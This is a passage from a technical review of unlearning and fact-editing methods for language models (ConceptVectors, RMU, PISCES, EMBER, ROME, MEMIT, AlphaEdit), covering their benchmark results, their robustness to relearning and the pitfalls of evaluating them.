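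*An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports an extreme case in classifiers, where adjusting only the output layer made accuracy on the forgotten classes negligible but left the underlying features intact. In language models, a method can also weaken the internal representation without deleting it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines "true forgetting" as producing a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. It finds that no existing method reliably achieves this, and that most gradient-based methods only suppress behaviour.

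### Value vectors for single concepts

Checking whether a concept has been removed from the weights requires knowing where at least some of the knowledge about it is. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConceptVectors, a benchmark for this purpose. It pairs concrete concepts with value vectors that help the model produce text about them.

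The researchers searched Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which have 352,256 value vectors each. In every layer, they ranked the vectors by their average score over the vocabulary and dropped 30% of them. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialised topic, and the researchers reviewed by hand the vectors rated above 0.85. They used only the middle and upper layers, because vectors in early layers tended to represent general or grammatical patterns. For example, vector 10,513 in layer 20 of the Llama model promotes the tokens "Harry", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "magic".

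This gave 130 candidates in Llama and 245 in OLMo. To test whether they mattered, Hong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one vector at a time and left the other weights unchanged. The model then answered ten questions about the vector's concept and others about five other concepts. They used BLEU to compare these answers with the model's answers before the noise was added, and kept a vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept much more than the others. The final benchmark has 105 vectors from Llama and 180 from OLMo.

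### What gradient-based unlearning leaves behind

Ordinary training changes each weight w in the direction that lowers the loss L, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, reverses the sign on texts about the concept:

w ← w + η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The texts become less likely, but the formula doesn't refer to where the model keeps the information, so any change that makes the output less likely meets the objective.

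Several methods refine this idea. Gradient difference adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. NPO lowers the probability of the model's original answers. DPO does this too, but also raises the probability of a preferred alternative, here a passage about another concept. RMU pushes the model's internal states for the concept towards random vectors while keeping those for neutral text close to their original values.

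The table shows how these methods changed Llama-2-7B-chat. The second column gives the overlap between the vector's top tokens before and after unlearning, where 1 means the lists are identical. The last two columns give the BLEU similarity between the model's new and old answers. For comparison, the table also includes MEMIT, which edits several MLP layers to change many facts at once, and direct damage to the concept vector.

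| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Cosine similarity to the old vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO, down-projections only | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
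| MEMIT, maximum-entropy version | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damage to the concept vector alone | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Fine-tuning greatly changed the models' answers but barely changed their concept vectors, even when Hong and colleagues trained only the down-projections. An enhanced version of RMU changed the vectors more, lowering their cosine similarity with the originals to 0.921. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that preference training left toxic value vectors in GPT-2 largely unchanged.

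Training could leave a value vector unchanged but disable its key, so that the model could no longer use the vector. The coefficients suggest that the model could still reach the knowledge. On questions about ten selected concepts, the concept vectors had a mean coefficient of 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Adversarial prompts mostly raised the coefficients again, to as much as 3.5 in the gradient-difference model.

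The low scores in the fourth column also make the fine-tuned models look better at removing the concept than they are. BLEU compares new answers with old ones, so it falls whenever the wording changes, and these models changed their answers about everything else almost as much as their answers about the concept.

### What damage to one vector does

Damaging only the concept vector changes less than 0.001% of the model's weights. In Llama, similarity to the old answers fell to 0.53 for the target concept but only to 0.95 for other concepts. In OLMo, it fell to 0.33 and 0.79. The gap between the two scores was 41 points in Llama and 45 in OLMo, while other methods reached at most 31 and 27. Damaging the vector of a randomly chosen other concept left answers about the target almost unchanged.

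Part of this selectivity is built into the benchmark. Hong and colleagues had kept only vectors for which noise hurt the target concept without hurting other concepts, so the same kind of damage was bound to look precise. They call the method an oracle because it starts from the right vector. The result shows that precise removal is possible for some concepts, but not how many concepts have such a vector.

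The damage was also incomplete. Llama's answers were still about half as similar to the original ones as identical text would be, and Hong and colleagues expect that other weights hold the rest of the knowledge. Under adversarial prompts, however, directly damaging the vector compared well with fine-tuning. On the ten selected concepts, it could keep Llama's answers about the target from recovering while similarity on other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. Fine-tuned models that changed other concepts as little revealed far more about the target. MEMIT, which edits about 44,000 value vectors per concept, was also robust, and it did better than the single-vector edit in OLMo. Hong and colleagues suggest that editing more vectors helps when the knowledge is spread across several of them.

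### Removing part of a value vector

Noise destroys everything a value vector writes, including whatever it contributes to other topics. A more careful edit would take out the concept and leave the rest. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called PISCES. It relies on sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of MLP layers. Since those outputs are sums of value vectors, the same autoencoder can also split a single value vector into features. PISCES then works in four steps:

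1. Apply vocabulary projection to every feature direction, and select the features whose highest or lowest tokens are mostly about the concept. A person checks the selection.
2. Split all the value vectors into features. For each concept feature f, find its largest activation in any value vector, M. Mark the value vectors in which f reaches at least τ × M, where τ is between 0 and 1.
3. In the marked vectors, replace the activation of f with −μ × M. Leave the other features as they are.
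4. Turn the features back into a value vector and write it over the old one.

For example, a value vector might be 3a + 2b, where a is a Harry Potter feature and b is a feature for English towns. If the largest activation of a in any vector is 4 and τ is 0.5, the threshold is 2 and the method marks this vector. With μ = 5, the new vector is −20a + 2b. The part about towns is unchanged, but the part about Harry Potter is strongly reversed rather than deleted, so the edit can backfire where the neuron's coefficient is negative. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tests PISCES again with values of μ from 4 to 60, so a strength of 5 is not extreme.

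The threshold τ exists because an autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly. Each rewritten vector contains a small error, and rewriting all of them would harm the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including golf, guns and uranium, from two models. They asked 50 open questions per concept and also tested neighbouring topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, and general knowledge, using the multiple-choice test MMLU. In a relearning test, they trained each model further on texts about the concept with the answers to the test questions removed, so if the model recovered those answers, the knowledge had still been there. The baselines were RMU, the LoRA-based method ELM, and the fact editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

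| Method | Concept | Neighbouring topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

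PISCES barely beats the best baseline at suppressing the concept, and in Llama it is level with RMU in the first three columns. Its clear advantage is in resisting relearning. After relearning, the Llama model edited with RMU regained almost all of its original accuracy, while the one edited with PISCES regained about two thirds, which is still a lot for a method meant to erase knowledge. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but the edited model lost over 40% of its MMLU score, so resistance to relearning can also result from general damage.

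PISCES is limited by the quality of its features. In Gemma, erasure worked best for concepts with clearly matching features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and worse for uranium, which had no precise features. Erasing concepts with many selected features tended to lower MMLU scores more, probably because more reconstruction errors added up. PISCES takes little compute once every layer has an autoencoder, but training those autoencoders takes a lot.

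### Producing an answer and recognising it

The 2025 results came from open-ended questions. Suslik and Geva, who had both worked on PISCES, tested it again a year later with Shafran and added multiple-choice versions of the questions. With four answers to choose from, the model only has to recognise the right one, and random guessing is right 25% of the time. They also tested CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress the autoencoder features of a concept. The table covers eight concepts, and they tuned every method's settings on the multiple-choice questions.

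| Method | Gemma, open | Gemma, multiple choice | Llama, open | Llama, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 74.2% | 74.5% | 86.2% |
| PISCES | 6.5% | 60.5% | 5.3% | 51.5% |
| CRISP | 2.5% | 28.7% | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| RMU | 8.2% | 43.2% | 4.8% | 25.2% |

After PISCES, the models could rarely produce the answers but still chose many of them correctly in multiple-choice questions. When Suslik and colleagues tuned PISCES on open questions instead, the Llama model chose the right answer 76.0% of the time, not far below the original model. They say they designed the method to suppress generation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes accuracy on erased concepts as near chance after PISCES, but this does not hold for multiple-choice questions.

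Fine-tuned unlearning did better here, and RMU reduced Llama's accuracy to chance. But a model that fails in both formats may still hold the knowledge. Across all 18 concepts in the study, relearning raised Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 23% to 70% after RMU and from 37% to 76% after CRISP, compared with 84% for the original model.

Relearning tests can also overstate how much knowledge a model recovers. The post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined the reasoning behind recovered multiple-choice answers and judged only 40 to 47% of them genuine. The rest came with contradictory or broken text. A rise in accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the knowledge recovered, and it helps to measure the model's internal states as well. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the target knowledge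 unlearning erased. The method first finds the layers that encode this knowledge, using a model without it as a baseline.

### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Knowledge may be recoverable after these edits because many methods change a late step in recall. When a model processes an athlete's name, MLP layers first add facts about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Blocking the extraction prevents the answer but leaves the fact in the stream, so it can still be recovered with another prompt or some retraining.

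Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this by fine-tuning different parts of three models with seven to nine billion weights. They assigned a false sport to 16 or 64 of the 1,567 athletes in their dataset. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where its accuracy rose fastest. They compared fine-tuning these layers with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning components that causal tracing selected for their effect on the output. The lookup and causal-tracing versions had the same number of trainable weights.

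Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40% more often than with any other choice of components. Retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after lookup edits and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. After the causal-tracing edits, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly, even though the model now named a different one.

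These results qualify Hase and colleagues' finding that knowing where a fact is stored is little help in choosing where to edit it. Guo and colleagues agree that this holds for facts located by causal tracing. But Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit produced the new answer, and location seems to matter more for whether the old answer survives. The evidence on relearning comes from a single task, because in the others the models recovered the facts too easily or not at all, whichever components had been trained. The edits also changed whole MLP layers, so the results support intervening at an early stage of recall but not editing single value vectors there.

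### Knowledge outside the MLP layers

A token's embedding, the vector with which the residual stream starts, already carries some knowledge. The embedding of "Hogwarts" has little to do with anything except Harry Potter. Suslik and colleagues therefore split the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share, and subtracted the concept's features from the tokens that had them:

e ← e − δ × (the part of e made up of concept features)

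The edit removes exactly that part when δ = 1, though larger values often worked better. This method, called EMBER, changed between 22 and 174 token embeddings per concept in Llama, at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Used on its own, it lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 84% to 46%. Random noise of the same size in the same embeddings lowered accuracy only to 77%, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as the choice of tokens.

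Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with their own MLP edit, which removes concept directions from the keys and value vectors of selected neurons. Editing only the keys tended to erase more than editing only the value vectors, but they edited both because a key edit leaves the content in the value vectors. The combination lowered Llama's multiple-choice score to 29%, and relearning raised it only to 35%, the best result in the study.

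Erasing concepts lowered accuracy on neighbouring topics from 92% to 76%, and on MMLU from 65% to 60%. After Harry Potter was erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but after Valentine's Day was erased, Llama answered a request for a romantic film with a repetitive loop. The edit also covers only English tokens, so the same concept may remain accessible in other languages.

### One vector, many vectors or fine-tuning

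Editing a single value vector is reasonable when the concept is narrow, one vector stands out as linked to it, and damaging that vector changes answers about the concept but not about related concepts. Even then, the edit weakens the model's knowledge of the concept rather than fully removing it. If partial loss is enough, the small size of the edit is an advantage.

Most topics are probably spread too widely for this. In Llama-3.1-8B, Suslik and colleagues found an average of 90 MLP features per concept when they judged features by the tokens that activate them, ranging from 28 for the Republic of Ireland to 146 for the COVID-19 pandemic. Removing such topics requires editing parts of many value vectors, and removing them robustly also requires editing key vectors and embeddings.

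Fine-tuned unlearning needs none of this groundwork. It works from a collection of texts, can change the attention layers, and works on concepts that have no clean feature. It is also better than PISCES at stopping a model from recognising an answer. These are good reasons to use it when people can access the model only through a service its operator controls, although adversarial prompts remain a risk. When the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, so suppressed knowledge is much less secure.

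The two approaches also work together. With the embedding edit added to RMU, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was 22%, and relearning raised it to only 47%, compared with 70% for RMU alone.

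## Changing facts with rank-one edits

Correcting a fact is more demanding than erasing a concept, which leaves open what the model should write instead. The model has to give one particular new answer, however the question is worded, without changing its other answers. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object.

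*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) for changing facts in a language model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on the same idea and can change thousands of facts.

### A whole layer as one memory

ROME treats the down-projection W of a single MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key, k, is the list of coefficients of all the layer's neurons at one token, and the value, v, is the layer's whole output at that token, so v = Wk. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 coefficients, and a fact can depend on any combination of them. Meng and colleagues point out that this differs from the neuron-by-neuron reading of the layer, in which each neuron has its own key and value.

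To change a fact, ROME needs a new pair, k* and v*. It finds and stores them in three steps:

1. Find k*. The model reads the subject after each of 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the coefficients at the subject's last token. Causal tracing suggested this token and the choice of a middle layer.
2. Find v*. Gradient descent searches for a layer output at that token that makes the new object likely. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle moves to Paris but remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
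3. Change W so that it returns v* when it receives k*.

### Deriving the update

Many matrices would satisfy the third step. ROME chooses the one that disturbs the layer's existing memories least. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of V the matching values. ROME assumes that training has left W as the matrix with the smallest total squared error between WK and V. Such a matrix satisfies

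WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where the superscript T means swapping rows and columns. The edited matrix W′ should have the smallest error among all matrices with W′k* = v*. The standard method for a minimum under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Here Λ is a column vector that still has to be found. Writing C for KKᵀ and subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

(W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

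The constraint now fixes Λ. Multiplying W′ by k* has to give v*:

Wk* + Λ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*) = v*

The expression (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, so dividing by it gives Λ and the full update:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

We can check the result by multiplying both sides by k*. The same number then appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels, leaving Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*.

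Nobody has the full list of a layer's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the coefficients on a sample of Wikipedia text. They need to do this only once per layer. The change to W is a rank-one edit. Its column vector, v* − Wk*, is the correction that the fact needs, and its row vector determines how much of that correction any other input k receives:

share of the correction = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

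The share is 1 for k* itself. Dividing by C shifts the edit away from combinations of neurons that are very active in ordinary text, where a change would do the most harm.

### Two neurons, two ways to edit

A layer with two neurons shows how a rank-one edit differs from editing one value vector. Suppose the columns of W, the two value vectors, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that C is the identity matrix, so dividing by it changes nothing. The subject produces the coefficients k* = (1, 0.5), and the new fact requires the output v* = (0, 2).

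The current output for k* is (1, 0.5) and the target is (0, 2), so the correction is (−1, 1.5). The denominator is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The first column changes by 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the correction, and the second by 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. A one-column edit adds the whole correction to the first value vector. Both edits return exactly (0, 2) for k*, but they change the outputs for other inputs differently.

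| Edit | First column | Second column | Change for input (1, 0) | Change for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | – | – |
| Rank-one edit | (0.2, 1.2) | (−0.4, 1.6) | (−0.8, 1.2), length 1.44 | (−0.4, 0.6), length 0.72 |
| First column only | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1.5), length 1.80 | None |

The rank-one edit has the smaller total squared disturbance, 2.6 versus 3.25, but it affects both inputs. The one-column edit doesn't affect any text in which the first neuron is inactive, but it does more damage where that neuron is active.

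C can change how ROME divides the edit between the columns. Suppose the first neuron is so active in ordinary text that its entry in C is 4, while the second neuron's is 1. ROME then puts more of the edit into the second column. The columns become (0.5, 0.75) and (−1, 2.5), and the matrix still maps k* to (0, 2).

A one-column edit changes a single value vector by the desired correction divided by the neuron's coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.1, the vector has to change by ten times the correction, which also greatly changes the layer's output for every other text that activates the neuron strongly. Storing a fact in one value vector therefore requires an unusually selective neuron.

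### How well single edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements compiled so that a model would not already assign them a high probability. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two scores give the share of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the true one. For neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, the true object should remain more probable.

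| Method | Edited statement | Rephrased | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The 2022 method Knowledge Neurons is the closest of these to value vector editing. It uses gradients to find the neurons most responsible for a fact, then adds scaled token embeddings to their value vectors. These edits barely changed the model's answers. That fits the view that facts about a subject depend on many neurons together, but it doesn't rule out storing a fact in a few value vectors, because better directions or strengths might have had more effect.

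Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed on rephrased prompts. ROME mostly avoided both problems. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the model's answer for the physicist Robert Millikan, whose field it had already wrongly given as astronomy. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

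A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit with a different subject. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the edit's rank-one structure can also be used to identify the edited layer.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts in one update

ROME requires each new fact to be stored exactly and cannot balance one new fact against another. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), instead minimises the squared error on old and new facts together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT.

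If the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of R are the corrections they need, the solution is

W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The constant λ, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. In the two-neuron layer with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would apply only 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the correction, so the layer would return (0.44, 1.33) for k* instead of (0, 2).

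MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers so that none of them has to change much. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the state that the residual stream should have after layer 8. It writes a sixth of the change needed to reach that state into layer 3, reruns the model, writes a fifth of the remaining change into layer 4, and continues until it writes the rest into layer 8. It reruns the model each time because each edit alters the keys in later layers.

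The table shows GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits. ROME made them one after another, while MEMIT and fine-tuning handled them together.

| Method | Edited statements | Rephrased | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's three scores probably indicate collapse rather than moderate success, because each score compares the probabilities of two objects, and a model that had lost all its knowledge would give either one the higher probability about half the time. ROME did well up to 10 edits and began to decline at 32. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, gave the new objects the higher probability but could no longer generate usable text. When there were only a few edits, ROME's carried over to rephrased prompts better than MEMIT's, a difference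 that Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

MEMIT's success at this scale depends on receiving all the facts at once. In practice, corrections arrive over months, and each new edit starts from an already edited model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The model lost just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME, but its answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse.

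### AlphaEdit: changing only what old facts do not use

MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to remove this trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes that do not affect a sample of old facts. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of those facts, a change Δ does not affect them when ΔK₀ = 0. Fang and colleagues say such changes lie in the null space of K₀.

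AlphaEdit takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes K₀K₀ᵀ. It then finds the directions that these keys hardly use, meaning the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01. Exact zeros are rare, so the protection is approximate even for the sampled facts. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the projection P = UUᵀ removes everything else from an edit. The final update is

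Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of facts edited earlier, which a penalty protects from change. I is the identity matrix, which comes from a penalty on large changes. P depends only on the old facts, so AlphaEdit computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

In the two-neuron layer, suppose the protected facts use only the first neuron, so that K₀ = (1, 0). The edit may then change only the second column, so in this small case the null-space constraint turns it into a value vector edit. Leaving aside the penalties, the layer returns (0, 2) for k* = (1, 0.5) only if the correction divided by 0.5 is added to that column, which changes it from (0, 1) to (−2, 4). The constraint keeps the output for the protected input (1, 0) the same, but the output for (0, 1) changes by (−2, 3), a length of 3.6, which is five times as much as with ROME.

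Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in successive batches of 100:

| Method | Edited statements | Rephrased | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT also changed 98.6% of the statements, and AlphaEdit's main gain was on neighbouring subjects, where it scored 75.5% against MEMIT's 63.6%.

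Even with AlphaEdit, Llama's score on neighbouring subjects fell by more than 21 points. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the facts in the sample. The neighbouring subjects in CounterFact share a property with the edited subject, so their keys are likely to resemble k*, and any edit that acts on k* will tend to act on them too.

### How few edits can break a model

These scores are poor evidence of whether the model still works in general. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that a single edit can ruin a model. After ROME inserted the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, the model wrote incoherent text and scored little better than guessing on three standard tests.

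To find more such cases, Yang and colleagues applied each CounterFact edit separately to a fresh copy of the model and measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Some edits drove it extremely high. They then ran the standard tests on the models produced by the 30 worst GPT-J edits, and all 30 had clearly lost ability. Single ROME edits also caused collapse in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. One raised Llama's perplexity to over 9,600.

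The usual locality test can miss this damage completely. An edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft got a perfect locality score, but the model's perplexity was 6,275 and it scored only 54.6% on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto failed the locality test, but perplexity was only 68 and the model scored 70.8% on the same reasoning test. Measuring perplexity takes much less time than running a full set of tests, so it is practical to do after every edit.

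Part of ROME's fragility comes from its original code, which did not use the same key throughout. Judging by the formula, this is dangerous because (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* can be close to zero when its two keys differ, and dividing by it then makes the edit very large. A corrected version, R-ROME, uses consistent keys. Other editing methods can also make a model collapse. When Yang and colleagues collected the facts that had triggered collapse and applied them one after another, almost every combination of model and method they tried collapsed within dozens of edits, including fine-tuning and MEMIT.

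Those cases were deliberately hard. Li, Liu and colleagues used ordinary edits in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) and tested general ability more widely, with benchmarks for knowledge, arithmetic, common sense, reading and safety. Most methods preserved the abilities of Llama-2-7B for fewer than 20 edits, and Li and colleagues put the usual limit at a few dozen. Knowledge Neurons caused a sharp drop in general ability in fewer than ten edits, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, did little harm after hundreds.

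After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, declined more slowly. Larger models were also more robust to ROME edits, but not to MEMIT edits.

### How far AlphaEdit moved the limit

Fang and colleagues report a much higher limit for AlphaEdit. Llama-3-8B kept its scores on six language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the other methods brought those scores close to zero after about 2,000. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the original code and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Their success rates closely matched the published ones up to 2,000 edits. The table gives the share of edited statements for which the model preferred the new object.

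| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

At 5,000 edits, the scores for rephrased statements and neighbouring subjects were also close to 50% in all four models, the same sign of collapse as with ROME. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the null space. That would not explain why GPT-J almost fully recovered after another 5,000 edits. They do not determine whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error.

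General ability declined more gradually, at least on the six original tasks. Llama-3-8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Most of that loss came after 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to under 0.1. The model also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound risky.

AlphaEdit works better on some architectures than others. It changed 99.8% of the statements in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma normalises the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which rescales the correction that AlphaEdit calculated. A value vector edit in such a model would be rescaled too. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited model already assigned Paris and Berlin about equal probability as answers, so the test setup may partly explain the failure.

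These results suggest that AlphaEdit raised the limit from dozens of edits to a few thousand in the models where it works well. Even that is uncertain, because Suresh and Hariharan's edited models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, while the probability scores still looked excellent. Replacing a faulty text-generation function fixed the unedited models' text but not the edited models' text. Fang and colleagues had reported fluent text after the same number of edits, and the published code was not enough to determine which result is right.

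### Letting the model finish its answer

Much of the editing literature tests models with teacher forcing instead of letting them write an answer freely. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester feeds the correct answer into the model along with the question and checks the model's prediction for each word of the answer. For the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model sees "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to predict "Röntgen", even if it would have started with another name. The test also stops where the correct answer ends, so it can't penalize anything the model would have added.

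Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the model, and let it reply in its own words until it stopped. Another language model judged the replies. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. In the first two columns, each edit starts from the original model. The last column shows the results after 1,000 edits, made one at a time, had accumulated in the same model.

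| Method | Teacher forcing | Free answer | Free answer after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| R-ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |

GRACE and WISE store new facts in added modules. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average across the six methods, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

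Many failures came after the right answer, so an edit can store a fact and still spoil the rest of the reply. One edited model kept repeating Röntgen's name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, R-ROME's success fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when the judge saw the full reply instead of one cut to the length of the correct answer.

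After 1,000 edits, only the fine-tuned model still answered more than half of the questions correctly, but fine-tuning had cut Llama-2's accuracy on the unrelated questions in the locality test to 7.2%. MEMIT did better when it edited all 1,000 facts in one batch, although no method exceeded 30% on Llama-3-8B in the batch experiments. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so its limit of a few thousand edits is based on comparisons of probabilities. A test with freely generated answers could give a much lower limit.

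### Facts that follow from the edit

A model that has learned a new fact should also use it when the prompt doesn't mention it. If cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a program for a smart oven needs a different default setting, and a commercial bakery needs different safety rules. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested such consequences in Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to a law of gravity with the wrong exponent.

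They compared AlphaEdit with two other ways of supplying the same claims:

- For the prompt, a language model wrote 20 persuasive versions of each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- For fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers trained the model on these with LoRA, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

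Three tests covered facts implied by the false claim. The model had to complete a practical task in which the claim mattered, answer a question about a direct consequence, and make a rough numerical estimate that depended on the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth.

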